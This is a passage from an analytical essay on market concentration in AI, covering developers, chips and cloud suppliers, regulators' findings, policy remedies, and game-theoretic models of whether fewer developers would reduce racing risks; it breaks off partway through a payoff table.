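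Competition can also restrain the spending race. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study mainly of AI's energy use, models two developers that first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Each gains less from extra capability than a single developer would. This agrees with Sutton's model on one point, since each firm there also spends less when it has more rivals, although a growing market still raises every firm's spending.

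### What weakens the monopoly argument

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion of revenue. On those figures, having two developers instead of one would raise the industry's total cost by only 17%.

These figures understate the fixed cost, because the $1 billion is a speculative estimate for a single model and the $5 billion is also rough. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on R&D compute as on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If a rival had to repeat all of that R&D to serve the same customers, total spending on R&D compute and serving would rise by 71%. It is still right to compare the fixed cost with demand, since *F* matters only in relation to *S*. But a high cost of inference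 doesn't by itself make room for more developers. In the entry model, the number of developers is √(*S*/*F*) regardless of *c*, the cost per answer.

Inference matters more when one developer runs short of capacity. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong ball factory that can't make enough balls for everyone. Once the factory is running at capacity, a second company may be able to expand supply as cheaply as the first. While Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in 2026, a rival with spare chips could have served some of Anthropic's customers for less.

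Differences between models weaken the argument further. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's personality, and that one model may write better code while another solves more mathematics problems. If enough customers have such preferences, a developer can charge more than its running costs without losing everyone to a cheaper rival. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack*, by contrast, argues that models are largely undifferentiated and customers can switch easily, so developers could end up selling a commodity. Anthropic's 85% margin suggests that *Up the Stack* overstates how similar the models were in early 2026, although the shortage could explain much of that margin.

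When companies buy from several AI developers, a newcomer can win part of a company's work without persuading it to abandon its current supplier. But these customers can also move work quickly when one developer cuts its price, which leaves developers less money to cover fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for more than one service, while common technical standards would help business customers switch. Splitting work among suppliers therefore helps competition most when their models are good at different things.

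Imitation reduces the fixed cost for anyone willing to sell a slightly older capability. Goldstein and Salib compare AI with a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. After three years, a second line would cost about 4% as much as the first, so the duplicated expense would hardly matter. In AI, followers can often match a leader within a year or so for a small fraction of the original cost.

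But imitation also leaves the leader less time to recover its spending. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month after running costs until others match it. The developer makes a $2 billion profit if its lead lasts 12 months and loses $6 billion if it lasts four. Imitation can therefore support many suppliers of last year's capabilities and very few developers at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek predicted much the same split in 2023. They disagree with Goldstein and Salib partly about whether customers who need the best model are in the same market as customers who don't.

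### What strengthens it

If a large developer's conversations with customers improve its model, and the better model attracts more customers, an early lead could keep growing. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback is real but that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that this feedback can even favour developers that are behind, if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before.

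*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) separates the data used to train a system from the data it needs as input for each prediction. Whether market power lasts depends heavily on whether companies can trade data. A newcomer that can buy good medical records for training doesn't need to have treated patients itself. If hospitals refuse to sell their records, or privacy law prevents it, a developer that already has access keeps its advantage.

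Goldstein and Salib think user data has become nearly irrelevant, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check, and engineers can create more of those problems without more users. Goldstein and Salib allow for exceptions, such as a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. Their argument would be weaker if progress came to depend more on this kind of real-world experience.

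A potentially stronger advantage comes from using AI to develop AI. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. Suppose a leader's model doubles its researchers' productivity, while rivals' older models raise theirs by 50%. In a year, the leader does two years' worth of unaided research and its rivals do one and a half, so its lead grows by six months. If the gains are only 20% and 15%, the lead grows by less than three weeks.

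The lead will grow only if this gain exceeds what rivals save by copying. Rivals also benefit from the leader's progress whenever it sells access to its best model. Korinek and Vipra add that the loop weakens if each new advance becomes much harder than the last. They think one developer might leave all the others behind if a model could eventually improve itself without human help.

When leading developers reserve computing power years in advance, even a company with plenty of money can struggle to get enough. In a shortage, an entrant has to outbid existing customers or wait for new chips, so its fixed cost may be higher than the leader's was. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described exclusive agreements with cloud companies as a way to get through such shortages. Long contracts also make established developers harder to dislodge, because those developers may cut prices rather than leave chips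 idle. But if a developer can cancel or resell its capacity, an entrant may be able to take over that capacity.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes two other ways a leader can discourage entry when a potential rival sees its price before deciding whether to pay a fixed entry cost, *F*. The leader can keep its technology closed enough that entry would be unprofitable even if the leader charged the monopoly price. It can also publicly commit to a low fee, which keeps the rival out and gives customers a better deal, but this works only if the leader has to honour the fee afterwards. Both methods work better when *F* is high, because a rival needs to expect larger profits before it will enter.

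### The legal scholars' disagreement

Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI applications have high fixed costs and low costs per query, and that the first on the market gets useful customer data before any competitor. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extended the argument to the whole supply chain. They found concentration within and across several layers, and attributed it to the structure of the technology.

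Goldstein and Salib's reply covers only models, not chips or cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. This omission is significant because even if there is room for five developers, the survival of some could depend on a cloud company that sells them computing power and also competes with them.

The scholars also disagree about what governments should do. Narechania and Sitaraman propose measures such as utility-style regulation and a public alternative to private AI. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work on innovation shows why the prospect of temporary monopoly profits can encourage investment. Goldstein and Salib argue that fast followers will compete those profits away before they do much harm.

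Their own scenario for 2045 shows how hard it is to combine very low prices with heavy spending on innovation. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, charge little more than their running costs, and make profits of about 1%, or $100 billion. Under Cournot competition, each of the four would instead have $2.5 trillion left to cover development. With only a little over $100 billion each, they could pay for frontier development only if its cost stopped rising quickly. OpenAI's R&D compute may already cost about $25 billion in 2026, and at its recent growth rate of about threefold a year, it would pass $200 billion in 2028. The scenario therefore works only if development spending levels off soon or prices are well above running costs.

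### What the prediction depends on

The basic entry model needs only *S* and *F*, but estimating *F* correctly requires knowing which costs a new developer would have to repeat. The other quantities show whether developers can earn enough to cover *F* and whether the leaders can keep raising *F* for everyone else.

| Quantity | There is room for more developers if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
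| Growth of customer spending relative to fixed cost | Spending grows at least as fast | Anthropic's revenue outgrew its R&D compute in early 2026 |
| Margin that remains when several developers compete | It stays well above zero, even with idle chips | About 85% for Anthropic, during a shortage |
| Extra development spending needed to double what buyers will pay | It is large | No direct measurement |
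| Share of the leader's costs that a follower can avoid | It is large, but the leader still has time to earn its money back | Large for older capabilities, uncertain at the frontier |
| Research speed-up from a leader's own AI, compared with its rivals' | The difference is small | Hard for outsiders to verify |
| Data that a newcomer can buy or generate | It is good enough to replace data from customers | Probably good for mathematics and code, less clear for physical work |
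| Computing capacity that the leaders have not reserved | It is plentiful, or they can resell what they don't need | Scarce in 2026, though some contracts can be cancelled |

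## Has the market become more concentrated?

Use of AI models has spread across many more developers since 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI still collect most of the revenue. Most of their suppliers have far fewer competitors than they do.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to big firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, so 5,200 corresponds to about two. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, the equivalent of five or six equal firms.

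### An index that halved

Du estimates that the HHI for developers fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized developers to five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The decline in the index slowed each year, from 1,343 points in the first to 925 in the second and 204 in the third.

Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" and concludes that it is correcting itself, which would make antitrust action less urgent. But Du uses the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500. Under the 2023 guidelines, the threshold is 1,800. By that standard, the market was highly concentrated in every period Du measured, and at the latest rate of decline, concentration would take more than another year to fall below the threshold.

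The data are a bigger problem. Du had no sales volumes and used proxies for market share that don't measure revenue. DeepSeek's annualised revenue in September 2026 was between $500 million and $1 billion, less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. The index's decline since 2023 is believable, because OpenAI had few serious rivals then, but its exact level is much less reliable.

### Tokens and dollars

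Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a much lower index of 1,149 by counting the tokens that each provider's models processed on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one interface. Every provider had less than a fifth of the total, and Chinese developers together had about 66%.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider. OpenAI is one of the two biggest developers by revenue, yet it never ranked first in the article's twelve months of OpenRouter data. People who choose a marketplace also tend to care about price and find it easy to switch, so OpenRouter's data probably make the wider market look more competitive than it is.

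The Chinese share also varies widely. It averaged 11% in 2025 and stayed above 30% from early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. For September, after the July peak, Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports 46.4% for Chinese models and 35.7% for American ones. Those shares leave 18% of tokens unassigned, while the July shares add up to 99%, so a difference in counting may explain some of the apparent drop. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

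Token counts also don't reflect differences in price. In September, Anthropic processed 14.8% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half the money spent there, so its customers paid nearly six times as much per token as everyone else's. Its lead in spending isn't secure. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Google's models took in more than Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time in 2026, though that was one day on one platform.

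Revenue shows nearly the opposite. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* breaks down the annualised figures for September 2026: about $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover paid access to their models, so they understate those companies' AI revenue.

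These eight companies' shares give an HHI of about 4,350. That figure is too high because it leaves out Google, Meta and many others. But the missing companies would need to earn more than $64 billion a year combined, spread thinly over many firms, to bring the index below 1,800. If Google alone earned that $64 billion, the index would still be about 3,100.

Even revenue is less lopsided than it was, with two dominant sellers instead of one. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, when Anthropic was far behind OpenAI. By August 2026 their combined figure was $105 billion, and by September Anthropic was the larger of the two.

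### Why heavy use can earn so little

Chinese developers' models can account for half of the tokens while the developers receive a tenth of the revenue, partly because their prices are low and partly because anyone can host an open-weight model without paying its developer.

Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. Other companies began hosting the model within hours. Twelve were hosting it after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew 17%, but the number of tokens Z.ai processed each day fell 70%. 张 cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

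Some of the money goes to companies that build products on open models. The coding company Cursor, for example, has said that it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026). Many of Cursor's paying customers may not know they are using a Chinese model.

Moonshot is trying to get some of this money back. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they make from hosting K3. If this works, open-weight developers could afford to spend more on research, but customers would lose some of the benefit of hosts competing on price.

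Direct evidence from American businesses shows a small shift toward open models. Ramp, which handles company spending, found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate these companies' purchases.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
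|---|---|---|
| Du's proxy shares | HHI of 2,086 in early 2026 | Actual sales |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | HHI of 1,149 in July 2026 | Direct customers and differences in price |
| Spending on OpenRouter | More than half to Anthropic in September 2026 | Direct customers |
| Businesses paying for platforms with open models | 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers in July 2026 | How much each business spends |
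| Revenue of eight developers | HHI of about 4,350 in September 2026 | Google, Meta and the companies that host open models |

The leading group of developers is very small when measured by revenue. Revenue is a better indicator than usage of which developers can pay for the next frontier model, though usage is better for judging whether customers have alternatives.

Customers also differ in what they accept as an alternative. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by about eight months. Someone who needs a chatbot to answer routine questions can use a model that far behind. A company that uses AI to find security flaws before attackers do may not be able to, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. An index that puts both customers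 in the same market will understate the first customer's options and overstate the second's.

Frontier model releases are much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. The HHI for organisations was about 490, but the same counts give roughly 4,000 when each country is treated as a single firm. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and a group of countries around the G7 as level in AI models, while that group dominates chips and cloud computing.

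### Who entered and who left

xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023 and both reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings. xAI led from September to November 2025, then dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek slid to seventh place in March 2026, released its V4 model in late April and was first by June, with 18–24% of all tokens. A market whose leader changes this often is more competitive than its HHI alone would suggest, at least for customers who can switch easily.

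AI developers find it harder to stay in the business than to enter it. Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* describes how China's field narrowed to a handful of leading start-ups after the "hundred-model war" of 2023. JPMorgan's Alex Yao sees the same rapid consolidation, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says*. The remaining start-ups depend heavily on patient investors. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated that DeepSeek's valuation was 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot's 50 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Logan Wright of Rhodium told CNBC that China's frontier developers would rely on a favourable stock market, which the country hasn't reliably had.

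Three American start-ups left the frontier of AI development in 2024 without formally being sold. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Amazon hired Adept's co-founders and much of its team. Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion. All three start-ups kept their names for a time, so a simple count of firms would still have included them.

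Inflection is the most revealing case because it had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier. But it had no other business to draw on, and $1.3 billion was small by later standards. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute alone in 2024.

In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates that the group was using the equivalent of about a million H100 chips by the end of the year, although the true number could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.6 million. A company with Meta's advertising profits can fall behind, change its managers and try again. Most start-ups can't, so Meta's return is weak evidence that the market is open to newcomers.

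### Why xAI rented out Colossus 1

xAI owned a great deal of its computing power, and this didn't keep it in the lead. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, agreed in May to lease the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put its capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. Even if each chip was only as powerful as an H100, that was over a third of the computing power xAI had been using at the end of 2025.

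Elon Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* adds that the older site's mix of chips made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models. Neither reason explains why xAI didn't keep the site to serve Grok's customers, as Anthropic planned to do for its own. Grok probably didn't have enough customers. Anthropic had the opposite problem, because it had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an 80-fold rate in the first quarter.

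Renting was therefore probably the better business. Anthropic's wider contract could bring SpaceXAI around $37 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue in September. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model" in a post quoted by Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That may be premature, because SpaceXAI still has the much larger Colossus 2.

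The lease also leaves Anthropic at risk of losing the capacity. Musk reserved the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observes that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm. Either company can also cancel the contract from early 2027. A developer with popular models can rent data centres instead of owning them, but it can't be sure that others will always be willing to rent to it.

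### Chips, memory and cloud computing

Akimitsu's figures show concentration rising sharply behind the developers.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three: 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix: about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Nvidia: about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: about 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML: 100% | 10,000 |

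The AI chip entry is 86 squared because Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share. For memory, the index implies that Samsung and Micron have a little over 20% each. According to Akimitsu, Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication. TSMC accounts for nearly all of that.

These are snapshots, so we can't tell from them whether suppliers have become more concentrated since 2023. Chip design may now be becoming less concentrated. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This is only one quarter's growth, but it shows that a buyer the size of Anthropic has a serious alternative to Nvidia.

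Chip designers share supply bottlenecks that more competition between them doesn't remove. Nvidia and Google both need high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging, so a customer who switches from one to the other still depends on the same few factories.

How much a concentrated supplier can raise costs depends on its product's share of what buyers spend. For small changes, ∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = *θ*, where *C* is the cost of a chip, *p* is the price of one input, and *θ* is that input's share of the cost. Memory makes up 63% of component costs, so a 10% rise in its price adds about 6.3% to the total. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a negligible part of the cost, so even a large price rise barely raises the chip's cost. The danger with gallium is losing the supply altogether, because China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

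The lower figure for cloud computing, 1,410, may make the market look more competitive than it is for frontier developers, who need very large clusters of AI chips. The figure measures revenue from cloud services of all kinds, including websites and file storage. Akimitsu calls cloud revenue a proxy for computing capacity. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, writes that models which appear to compete may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

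### Suppliers that also invest and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. A supplier in that position can favour some developers by giving them new chips first when there aren't enough, charging them less than others, or promoting its preferred model to its cloud customers. It can also learn how fast a rival is growing from how much capacity the rival orders.

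Whether a cloud company would want to harm a rival depends on what it would lose by doing so. Suppose it can earn $200 million by renting a block of chips to a developer, or $240 million by using them to serve customers with its own model. It would keep the chips because that earns more. But if it also owns 20% of the developer, which would have made $500 million with the chips, refusing to rent them would cost it another $100 million as a shareholder, so it is better off renting.

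A cloud company's stake in a developer can therefore protect that developer from its supplier. But developers without such an investor lack this protection, and the cloud company has a reason to serve the developer it partly owns first. Anthropic has several of these investors, but a new start-up might find them all committed to its competitors.

So far, large suppliers have been willing to sell to rivals that can pay, as Google has done with Anthropic even though Claude competes directly with Gemini. Suppliers could still be treating customers unequally on prices, delivery dates or the order in which they receive chips, but outsiders rarely see this information.

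Vertical integration, where one company controls several layers, can also lower prices. Suppose customers would take 100 units of an AI service if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and that each unit costs $20 to supply. A single integrated monopolist maximises its profit by charging $60 and sells 40 units. If separate monopolists control the computing power and the model, the supplier charges the developer $60, the developer adds its own markup and charges $80, and customers buy only 20 units. The two companies make a combined profit of $1,200, compared with $1,600 for the integrated one, so the companies and their customers are all worse off. Economists call this double marginalisation. It is a reason to let Google design chips, run data centres and build models, although Google might still treat outside developers unfairly.

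### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue or profit, some say over the developers' decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for these developers to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power and engineers. They didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

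Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began in 2023 by reviewing AI models. Akimitsu notes that the review treated computing power only as a barrier to entry. The CMA then examined several AI deals as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger but was unlikely to harm competition, because Inflection was too weak a rival. It concluded that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, fell outside its merger powers.

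A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had roughly 30–40% of the British market and that competition wasn't working well. It recommended investigating whether both companies should face special rules. Two firms with 30% each produce an HHI of 1,800 even without counting other firms, so the British cloud market's HHI is clearly higher than Akimitsu's global figure.

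In a 2024 analysis, the European Commission identified access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power, according to Marciniak. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms. In February 2026 it told Meta that, in its preliminary view, Meta had broken competition law by shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. It said it might order Meta to let them back in while the case continued.

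Merger law has been a poor fit for many of these deals. It mostly applies when one company gains control or influence over another, but a cloud company can shape a developer's choices through a contract while owning little of the developer. Hiring a start-up's staff can also remove a competitor without a conventional takeover. The European Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger but never ruled on it, because the national governments that had asked for a review withdrew their requests after a court limited the Commission's powers.

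### What could governments do?

Interoperability rules would require cloud companies to use common technical standards and make it easy to move data and software elsewhere. Marciniak recommends them to reduce dependence on a single provider. They would most help customers who have tied years of data and office software to one company. They would do much less for a developer in a chip shortage, when other clouds may also be full.

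Authorities could instead limit exclusive deals, such as a developer's promise to buy only from its investor. The main objection is that lenders rely on long commitments like Anthropic's when they finance new data centres. A narrow ban could avoid this problem by prohibiting exclusivity but still allowing developers to guarantee a minimum payment. Anthropic already has minimum commitments to both Google and Amazon, so suppliers evidently don't need exclusivity to invest. A narrow ban would change little for Anthropic, because its guaranteed payments are large enough to discourage it from leaving either supplier.

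Separation would go further and stop a company from running a large cloud business while also developing frontier models. The cloud company would then have no model of its own to favour over a customer's. But separation would also risk the double markup described above, and it would cut Google's AI lab off from the cloud profits and custom chips that make it a strong competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. Few companies can pay for frontier development, so weakening one of them could leave customers with less choice.

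Utility-style regulation, which Narechania and Sitaraman favour, would let companies stay integrated but require them to serve rivals on fair terms, possibly at regulated prices. Those prices would be hard to set because a data centre's annual cost depends on how long its chips stay useful. If a regulator assumed seven years and the chips stayed useful for only three, owners would have to sell at a large loss and would stop building. If it assumed three years and they stayed useful for seven, developers would pay nearly twice what the capacity cost. A duty not to discriminate, which requires only that similar customers get similar terms, avoids most of this problem, but it would be hard to enforce because every large contract is different.

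None of these remedies would do much to reduce concentration in memory, packaging or lithography, where the leading companies are in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Akimitsu argues that governments will have to rely on export controls and industrial policy in these markets. Export controls can keep a product from a rival country, but they don't create a second supplier. Subsidies might, though new factories take years to build and would still depend on ASML for their most advanced machines.

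## Would fewer developers make AI safer?

Having fewer AI developers can make the public safer even if it is bad for customers. When high costs keep the field small, developers may feel less pressure to skip tests, and fewer of them have to agree before the industry can slow down. But how hard companies race also depends on how closely matched they are and how much they can see of what their rivals are doing. The few companies that could coordinate most easily also already hold a great deal of private power.

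### Why a small field could help

Each additional developer adds a chance that someone will make a reckless decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everybody. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is about 10% with two developers, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. The number of developers matters less when they rely on the same research, because they will often make the same mistake.

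The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. High costs keep most such projects far from the frontier.

A small group should also find it easier to agree. Suppose a slowdown works only if everyone joins, and a developer is 90% sure that each rival will join. Its confidence that the slowdown will hold is then 90% with one rival, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

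### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the pressure to cut corners, in a report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
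- *e* is the hostility between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

If two fully hostile teams with µ = 1 take equal precautions, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each wins half the time.

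1. If one team lowers *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. When *s* is 0.8, the extra chance of winning is therefore worth 0.008.
3. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005.
4. The gain is bigger than the cost, so both teams keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5, where the two are equal.

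The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, even though both teams would have been better off with full precautions. The paper's formulas give these risks for other cases with µ = 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
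| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less hostility between them reduce the risk here. The risk increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close drops precautions to stay ahead.

Having more teams can be safer. If each team knows only its own capability, hostility is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

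High costs could also affect µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If the developer with the most chips nearly always wins, developers gain little by skipping safety tests. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising µ from 1 to 5 lowers the risk from 67% to 19%, a bigger improvement than going from five teams to two. But safety tests use chips and staff time that could go towards the next model. Expensive computing could therefore make skipping them more tempting, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

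These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one prize and each team chooses its precautions once. Real developers sell products for years and can respond when a rival speeds up or slows down.

### Two close rivals can be worse than five

In the model, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by *e*. If two fully hostile teams are 0.1 apart, the leader takes 10% of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If there are five such teams but the leader is 0.6 ahead of the second, the risk is 40%. When capabilities are public, having more teams raises the risk only because it tends to reduce the leader's lead.

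The ten best models of late 2025 were only about four months apart in capability. If the bottom eight developers had dropped out, the top two would have been just as close. High costs therefore reduce the pressure from close competition only if they also widen the gap between the leaders.

Companies that expect few to survive can race harder, because coming second could mean losing the business. In the model's terms, hostility between teams (*e*) rises as the number of teams (*n*) falls, and the two changes have opposite effects on risk. With µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two fully hostile teams have a 50% risk of disaster, while three teams with hostility of 0.5 have a 33% risk.

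Later work supports the idea that two competitors are enough for a dangerous race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safety precautions cost extra and developers who skip them move faster. If the goal takes 30 steps, a careless developer moving 1.5 times as fast as a careful one reaches it in 20 rounds instead of 30. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a similar race. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a player's own risk, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe development resulted from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. The players had no safety staff or regulators, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to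 skip precautions than of what a company would do.

### What if rivals can see each other slow down?

Knowing more about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where no one can react, but it can help when developers can respond to each other over time.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep developing AI until they choose to stop for good. Each extra month of development raises a company's profits but could bring a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company stops when the monthly risk outweighs the proportional gain in profit.

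Suppose each extra month of development permanently raises a developer's profits by 1% if its rival is far behind and by 2% if its rival is level. Suppose the monthly risk of disaster starts near zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A monopolist would stop after ten months, when the total risk is about 5%. Two rivals that can see each other's progress would stop between the tenth and twentieth months, and the total risk by the twentieth is about 18%.

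This supports the case for fewer developers, although even the monopolist accepts some chance of disaster. The result for two rivals also depends on each quickly noticing when the other stops. If they take too long to notice, or don't trust each other to act rationally, both may continue until disaster is certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

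*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing. Keeping pace with safety research then raises profits by 10% a year without risk. The companies do better by keeping that pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

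That threshold is very high. Companies that count only their own lost profits would choose to race at a risk of 9% a year, which the public would surely reject. If the risk is high enough, the two companies can hold back without a contract, but at lower risk they might race even though both would prefer not to. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices.

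### When does competition reward caution?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. A small table shows how they work. Each number is the payoff a developer gets, given its own choice and its rival's.

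| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
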